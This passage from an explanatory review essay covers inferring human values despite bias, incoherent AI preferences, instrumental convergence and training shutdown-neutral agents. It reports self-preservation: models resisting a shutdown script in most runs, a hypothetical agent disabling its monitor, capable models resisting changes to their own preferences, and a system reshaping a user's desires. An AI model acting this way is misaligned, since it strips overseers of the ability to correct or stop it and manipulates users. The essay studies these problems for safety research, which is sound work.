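| Unknown, but learning starts from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Unknown, but the rewards in some mazes are known | 89.5% |
| Unknown, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The method in the last row learned almost nothing about what the simulated people valued, but it was better at predicting what they did. For people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of their moves in new mazes, compared with 63.6% for the method that started from a near-perfect planner. High held-out accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has found someone's values.

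Knowing a person's bias can even make her values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so an observer can't infer her preference from her behaviour. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes better.

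Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. On this view, many biases are shortcuts, and the longer someone has thought about a choice, the better evidence it is of what she wants. This would exclude the Alice who always picks the worst action, because nobody saves effort that way. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice. It is also a normative assumption of the kind they call for, so it supports their conclusion.

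People's shared assumptions can also be wrong. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked language models to predict people's choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. For people's actual choices, the correlation was 0.48. GPT-4o also inferred people's preferences from their choices in nearly the same way as human judges did (a correlation of 0.97), because people overestimate each other's rationality too. An assistant that reasons like this may mistake a user's errors for her wishes, as her friends might.

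Researchers can also collect evidence other than choices. Xing analysed 31,854 trials in which people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The time people took indicated how much closer one bar was, while each choice contained almost no information about this. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Companies that employ raters could record their response times, though judging an essay may not work like judging an angle. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that an observer can't identify a user's confirmation bias from her choices alone, but can after a period in which her choices earn no reward, except in the case of some fixed biases.

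### Giving less weight to biased judgements

When researchers know which biases to expect, they can correct for them during training. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, multiply the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a weight β. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a bias, and the weight is

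β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ sets how much suspicion the method tolerates and k sets how sharply the weight falls beyond that. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. A choice with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the scores.

They tested this on questions that tend to trigger 29 kinds of bias, using simulated raters who gave three biased answers for every correct one. Before training, the language model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. Ordinary training reduced this to 1.8%, while training with the weights raised it to 67.6%. When only half of the simulated answers were biased, the model answered 47.9% correctly after ordinary training and 82.7% after training with the weights.

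These large gains depend on the judge. For biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For those it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The questions also had correct answers. For example, a woman can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. A question about how to balance honesty and kindness has no such answer, so a judge that labelled one side as biased would impose its own values.

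### Keeping more than one score

If raters disagree because they want different things, developers can keep the disagreement instead of averaging it away. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, does without scores. A neural network predicts how often raters would prefer one answer to another, and training looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, this policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time. Always giving the brief answer would only tie with it, since

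⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓ = ½.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lists several other methods that replace Bradley-Terry scores because the scores can't represent cycles. But representing a cycle doesn't guarantee that people get what they want. Ana would get the brief answer only a third of the time, and she would get the funny one, which she likes least, just as often. The method doesn't always protect minorities either. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that if one answer beats each of the others, even with only 51% of the vote, the policy always gives that answer, at least when training doesn't penalise the loss of variety.

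Letting the score depend on who is asking and why would serve the three raters better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe systems that score each quality of an answer separately and combine the scores with weights that suit the context. Suppose a long answer gets 3 for thoroughness and 1 for brevity, while a short one gets 1 and 4. For a student who cares mostly about thoroughness, with a weight of 0.8 on thoroughness and 0.2 on brevity, the long answer scores higher, 2.6 to 1.6. For a driver with the opposite weights, the short answer scores higher, 3.4 to 1.4.

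A system can also leave the weights unspecified and prefer an answer only if it is better on every quality. It then has a preferential gap between the long and short answers and can ask the user to choose. Separate scores also have drawbacks. Developers need enough judgements to fit the weights for each context, and must decide which differences between contexts matter. A system rewarded under context-dependent scores might also try to steer its user into a context where high scores are easier to get.

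Asking users directly works best when a conflict is specific. Language models that act for users sometimes recommend one flight when they price each separately and another when they compare the two. An assistant that detects this can show its user both recommendations and ask which she prefers. But her answer may depend on how the assistant asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments about Allais's choices, and some changed their minds about which answer was rational.

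### Norms that suit a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a general-purpose assistant shouldn't aim to satisfy its user's preferences. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, often at the moment of choosing. These preferences can be incomplete, change over time and depend on other people. When preferences conflict, they don't determine which ones an assistant should follow.

They propose that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role. In their view, a good assistant admits when it doesn't know what a user wants, helps them understand a hard choice without pretending one option is best, and refuses to harm others for them. They point out that raters already judge answers by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, rather than by what they personally would enjoy. So developers who say they are training on preferences are in practice training systems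 to follow norms.

The proposal also changes how a system should treat conflicts between people. People often use a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue for adding up everyone's preferences. If each person and the AI system satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't apply if people have preferential gaps, because they then have no utility functions to add up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected agree on norms instead. For example, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but a fair agreement could let the copyright holders veto it.

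This account more accurately describes how developers use raters' judgements than the usual talk of preferences does, but it doesn't avoid the earlier problems. Raters can disagree about what makes an answer helpful, and majority votes about helpfulness can form a cycle as easily as votes about taste. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that a good assistant still has to work out what its user wants. To do that, it needs assumptions about the user's mistakes. They also warn that oppressive social norms can distort people's preferences, but the norms for assistants will come from the same societies.

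A supporter of utility functions could also argue that no system can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, so little is lost by approximating them with consistent ones. This argument is reasonable for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept a single score. It is less convincing for an assistant that advises someone for years, because small corrections to that person's preferences could together lead them to live a different life.

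### Finding a value or replacing it

Some corrections seem to bring people's choices in line with what they already valued. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's participants missed an extra $10 that everyone noticed when shown the totals. They all wanted more money, so adding up the totals for them would only correct their arithmetic.

In the disease problem, by contrast, lives saved and deaths both describe the outcomes accurately, so a system that makes someone consistent by keeping one answer needs a reason to discard the other. Similarly, someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against her wedding album may have no hidden ranking to discover. If she has none, a reward model that scores the album higher has added a preference.

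Horter and colleagues recognise that reinterpreting people's choices risks paternalism, but reply that they do it only where decades of experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for errors about probability, but not for choices like those in the Allais paradox, where people disagree about which answer is rational even after hearing the arguments.

A system that acts on its theory of someone's mistakes may also have a reason to change her. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person is partly irrational, a system maximising her inferred reward can do better by taking over her decisions. It can also gain by giving her new desires. Suppose the system assigns a 1% probability to the theory that whatever she pursues after it intervenes is what she really values. If it leaves her alone, she gets a reward of 10 either way. If it makes her crave something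 plentiful, she gets 100 if the theory is true and 9.5 if it is false. The expected reward from intervening is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 ≈ 10.4, which is more than 10, so the system intervenes.

Afterwards she would say she was satisfied. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if developers judge a system only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences, they can't tell whether it respects people's choices or shapes what they want. Her later approval is therefore weak evidence that a correction was right, especially if the system influenced that approval.

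Her reaction is better evidence if she sees both of her conflicting answers and their consequences before anything changes, and can keep either one. Researchers could vary the order and wording of the explanation. If she resolves the conflict the same way each time, her choice probably reflects something she already valued. If her choice depends on which answer the system shows her first, the system is helping to create the preference it reports.

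## Predicting and shaping AI systems that do not fit one utility function

Even a goal as modest as fetching coffee gives a robot a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Money, computing power and freedom of action would also help with most goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue many of the same means. Most of this argument doesn't depend on an agent having a single coherent utility function, so the inconsistencies of current models offer little reassurance.

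### Counting goals

The best-known formal version is a 2021 theorem by Alex Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad (2026) explains and criticises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In the theorem's setting, an agent gets a reward for each state it visits. Suppose a patient agent can shut down for good, or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it likes best. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them, so the agent keeps running in the other 18. The same holds for any four different rewards. In this sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open.

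The same count applies to preferences. If we relabel the outcomes in a ranking of lotteries that satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, we relabel its utility function in the same way, so 18 of the 24 relabelled rankings also favour staying on. Coherent preferences over states are therefore some evidence that an agent will avoid shutdown, but coherent preferences over whole histories of actions and observations are not, because each first action leads to equally many histories, as in the example with two doors and three buttons.

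The result also depends on how we divide up the states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room has three, the same counting implies that 97% of reward assignments favour Dreamland. A sophisticated agent would presumably recognise that the different ways of counting sheep are very similar. But then we can predict little about its behaviour from the number of states, and we need evidence about what it values. This is a strong objection to the counting, but it doesn't affect the coffee argument, because a robot that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid Dreamland too.

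Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He assigns each possible world a random value, independent of the others, with the same average for all of them. For any two acts with different expected results, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. When she has more options, or several choices in a row, he finds three biases:

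- She favours acts that leave less to chance. If the values follow a normal distribution and she can choose between one certain outcome and two coin flips, with no outcomes in common, she takes the certain one about 37% of the time instead of a third.
- She tends to keep her desires. Suppose keeping them lets her choose between a and b later, while changing them would make her choose a. There are three possible results, and the one that involves changing her desires is the best only a third of the time.
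- She favours acts that leave her more choices. If she can take one of ten prizes, offered on successive days, she takes the first only if she likes it best, which happens a tenth of the time.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. An option can leave more choices open and still make survival less likely. Suppose Sia, Gallow's hypothetical AI, can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and she gets the same choice again each time she survives. Most of her possible plans begin with pulling the trigger.

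However, two particular plans can be equally likely to be best even if most of the available plans begin the same way. If nine of ten plans start with earning money, random desires will usually favour earning money. Much therefore depends on whether resources open up more plans, which decision theory alone can't settle. Gallow says objections should target his distribution over desires. For forecasting, that distribution is the weak point, because developers don't draw goals at random. They train systems on particular tasks, and we would need to know which goals that training produces.

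### Which steps need coherence

Thorstad separates the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it, and both from the claim that it will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The steps of the argument require different amounts of coherence:

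| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Staying on would help the agent | A goal that depends on later events |
| The agent acts to stay on in some situation | Enough competence, and no stronger motive against it there |
| The agent keeps doing so for years, in many settings | Motives that last, or settings that keep triggering them |
| Most utility functions favour staying on | A complete utility function over states, and a reason to treat the relabelled functions alike |

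Only the last row requires full coherence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes predictions about an agent's instrumental goals that assume only minimal instrumental rationality. A commenter quoted on the page *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* suggests asking whether an agent cares about what happens in the future, instead of how closely it resembles a von Neumann-Morgenstern maximiser.

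Current models show that resisting shutdown requires little coherence. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 13 models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, they learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. With an instruction in the prompt to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only with an instruction that shutdown had priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

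A utility function that ranks only "on" and "off" can't fit these results. One that also accounts for instructions might, and including them would pass Broome's test, since a request is a good reason to behave differently. As Thorstad points out, the experiment is weak evidence that a model would resist when its actions could cause a catastrophe, because nothing harmful was at stake. But an unfinished task and an unclear instruction were enough for the models to resist, even without a stable desire to survive.

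Incoherence does not make an agent safe. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of trying to disable its monitor in each situation, independent of the others. Over 300 situations, the chance that it tries at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. Its good behaviour in the other situations doesn't undo the attempt, and a short test would probably miss the tendency.

### Characters, triggers and chance

Forecasters who give up on a single utility function could instead think in terms of personas. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that a language model resembles an actor who can play many characters. As Ajayi and colleagues summarise it, a model learns many possible personas from its training text and starts to play one of them in a conversation. They also report later evidence that personas are more than a surface effect, because researchers have found stable internal representations that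 correspond to personas and link different aspects of a model's behaviour.

If this is right, a model's answers within a conversation should be correlated even on unrelated topics. Suppose context selects a bold character or a cautious one with equal probability, and the bold one takes a risky option 90% of the time while the cautious one takes it 10% of the time. Before we see any answers, the chance of a risky choice is 50%. After one risky choice, the chance that the character is bold is 90%, so the chance of another risky choice is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A random utility model with independent variation would still predict 50%. A model could also produce correlations by copying its own earlier answers, so researchers should look for them between quite different kinds of choice, such as taking risks and telling white lies. It would be stronger evidence if changing the internal representation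 of a character moved many preferences together.

Alternatively, particular cues may trigger particular values, as DragonGod and Turner suggest. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests. GPT-OSS-20B similarly picked up a useless key in some of its grids. If an agent turns aside only when a key is in view, a triggered habit predicts its behaviour better than a positive utility for keys, which would imply that it should also look for keys it can't see. Unlike the account based on characters, this one implies that removing the key would change the agent's route without changing its honesty or its taste for risk.

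Nottingham's proposal, which gives every state its own probabilities, assumes the least. We should prefer it if a model's choices in some contexts don't help us predict its choices in others. Current evidence suggests that they do help, since fitted utilities predict most new comparisons and the broad order of outcomes stays the same when the writing task changes. Even if the proposal is wrong, developers could follow Nottingham's practical suggestion to restrict the inputs a system receives and expand them very gradually. She cites Joe Carlsmith's distinction between a system that would behave well on any physically possible input and one that behaves well on the inputs it will actually receive.

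Researchers could compare all of these with a single utility function by fitting each to a model's choices in several contexts and testing its predictions in a new one. A single function should predict best if the model's values stay the same across contexts. If a few answers in the new context greatly improve predictions about unrelated topics, that favours characters. If cues in the prompt are enough to predict the model's choices before it has answered anything, that favours triggered values. The accounts can also be combined, since each character might have its own utility function, so the comparison should penalise accounts that need many extra parameters.

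### Rewriting a model's utilities

Developers who dislike a model's measured values can try to replace them. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility control and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B. They had a language model simulate an assembly of citizens with characteristics drawn from US census data, and recorded the distribution of the assembly's preferences on each question. They then trained Llama to give answers with the same distribution. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On a map of political preferences, Llama also moved away from the cluster that contains most language models.

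The method assumes that a model's preferences are worth making consistent, provided they are the right ones. However, the training and the main test both used forced choices, so the 90.6% result shows that a model can learn to answer a survey differently. On open-ended questions, the share of answers with the highest fitted utility fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Mazeika and colleagues see this as mostly preserving the link between utilities and behaviour, but the link was already weak. In the experiments by Trhlik and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's choices also changed less between writing tasks than any other model's, so a larger model might apply its new values in fewer settings.

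The target also has problems. The citizens were simulated, so the model may have learned another model's stereotypes of Americans. An assembly can have cyclical majorities, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo. And a model trained to match the assembly's split votes may seem to have weak preferences even if every citizen had strong ones.

### Training without a preference about shutdown

Thornley wants to give agents incomplete preferences deliberately, so that they have no reason to prevent or cause shutdown. His argument concerns an agent that can shut down now (S) or carry on with a task in a worse way (A) or a better way (A⁺). A useful agent must prefer A⁺ to A. If it is indifferent between S and A, it must prefer A⁺ to S, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown when A⁺ is possible. If it is indifferent between S and A⁺, it must prefer S to A, which gives it a reason to cause shutdown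 when A is the alternative. Thornley, commenting as EJT, explains that an agent with complete and transitive preferences can't avoid both problems. An agent with a preferential gap can, because it may prefer A⁺ to A but have no preference between S and either of them.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. Such an agent could still prefer doing an hour's work well to doing it badly, but would have no preference between working for an hour and working for two. Together with some further conditions, POST implies that the agent never gives up anything it values to make one length more likely than another. Resisting shutdown usually requires such a sacrifice, so the agent shouldn't do it.

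Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train this. Their reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length and to do well whichever one it gets. In grids where agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown, the researchers measured two things:

Neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

Usefulness = Σ p(l) × (expected coins at length l) / (most coins possible at length l)

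Here p(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. If there are two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time has a neutrality of 1, the maximum, and an agent that always picks the longer one has a neutrality of 0.

On unfamiliar grids, the agents trained this way were 11% or 18% more useful than ordinary agents, depending on the learning algorithm. Cullen and colleagues also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on a new kind of choice, where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Qwen's average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts. After training, it was the most likely choice on 1% of prompts for Qwen and almost none for Llama.

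These results are encouraging but fall short of the theory, under which the agent should never give anything up to influence its shutdown. Qwen would almost never interfere with its shutdown if a developer always used the model's most probable choice, but it would in about 30% of cases with ordinary random sampling.

#### The price of neutrality

Thorstad objects that an agent can get a perfect usefulness score and still collect fewer coins than an ordinary agent would. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press the button and collect ten in a longer one. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets ten coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 5.5. Both score 1 for usefulness, because each collects as many coins as possible in the time it has. The loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. Thorstad calls this loss a safety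 tax, and notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

Making an agent neutral about how long it runs should reduce its usefulness less when changing that length takes effort, because the agent won't spend effort to stop early or to keep going, and people can decide how long it runs. The loss would be large for a robot that has to recharge its own battery.

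He also doubts that we need such agents. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down may change what an AI system expects to happen if it continues. Suppose continuing is normally worth 10 to the agent, shutting down 0 and a disaster −1,000. If the request raises the agent's estimate of the probability of disaster from almost zero to 5%, continuing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so the agent shuts down.

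The calculation works only if the agent dislikes the disaster as much as we do. In reply to another proposal, Thornley similarly argues that information about what people would approve of is useful to an agent only if its goal is to do what they really want. His own proposal is meant for agents whose goals we got wrong. He also thinks it requires agents to learn something simpler, because a rule against giving something up to change the length of a run doesn't depend on what people want, whereas a rule against manipulating shutdown does. He accepts that training would have to cover many ways of influencing shutdown.

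POST doesn't correct bad values, so a neutral agent could still do harm in the time it has. Utility control alone doesn't solve the shutdown problem, because a model with the assembly's values might resist shutdown to promote them. Developers could in principle combine the two by using the assembly's utilities to compare runs of the same length. But if later training rewarded the agent for staying on, the agent might come to prefer longer runs, and POST requires it to have no preference between runs of different lengths.

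### Trust and the danger of consistent bad values

Ajayi and colleagues argue that we can trust an agent only if its values are both reasonable and coherent. Someone who has made an acceptable choice in every case we have seen may still be impossible to trust if we cannot predict the next one from those choices. The same is true of an AI system that has to act in situations its developers never tested. Other agents also need to be able to predict what the system will do before they can rely on its commitments and cooperate with it. Ajayi and colleagues therefore hope that tests like their ladders will provide a signal for training agents to be more coherent.

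This is a good argument for coherence in an agent whose values are acceptable, but coherence may make an agent with unacceptable values more harmful. Suppose an agent must stick to its aim through all ten steps of a harmful plan. If it has a 90% chance of doing so at each step, it completes the plan with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. At 99% per step, the probability is about 90%. Grace expects reform to make agents pursue their existing aims more effectively, which could also lead to more harm if those aims are bad.

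Mazeika and colleagues provide some survey evidence for this worry. They measured models' willingness to accept large changes to their own future preferences and found that more capable models were less willing. The same models disliked outcomes in which they gained coercive power, so the trend wasn't simply towards worse values. Both findings come from hypothetical questions, and measured preferences have so far poorly predicted how models work on tasks.

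Consistency can also make bad values easier to find. Twenty random tests have a 12% chance of missing a flaw that appears in one context out of ten, while the first test should reveal a flaw that appears in every context. But an agent that consistently wanted to avoid correction might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

Developers can make some of a model's values coherent and leave others alone. Ajayi and colleagues cite work in which training a model to respond consistently reduced flattery of users and made the model harder to trick into breaking its rules. The same approach could train a model to comply with shutdown requests whether it is solving maths problems or writing a news article, without also teaching it a fixed exchange rate between pandas and cockroaches.
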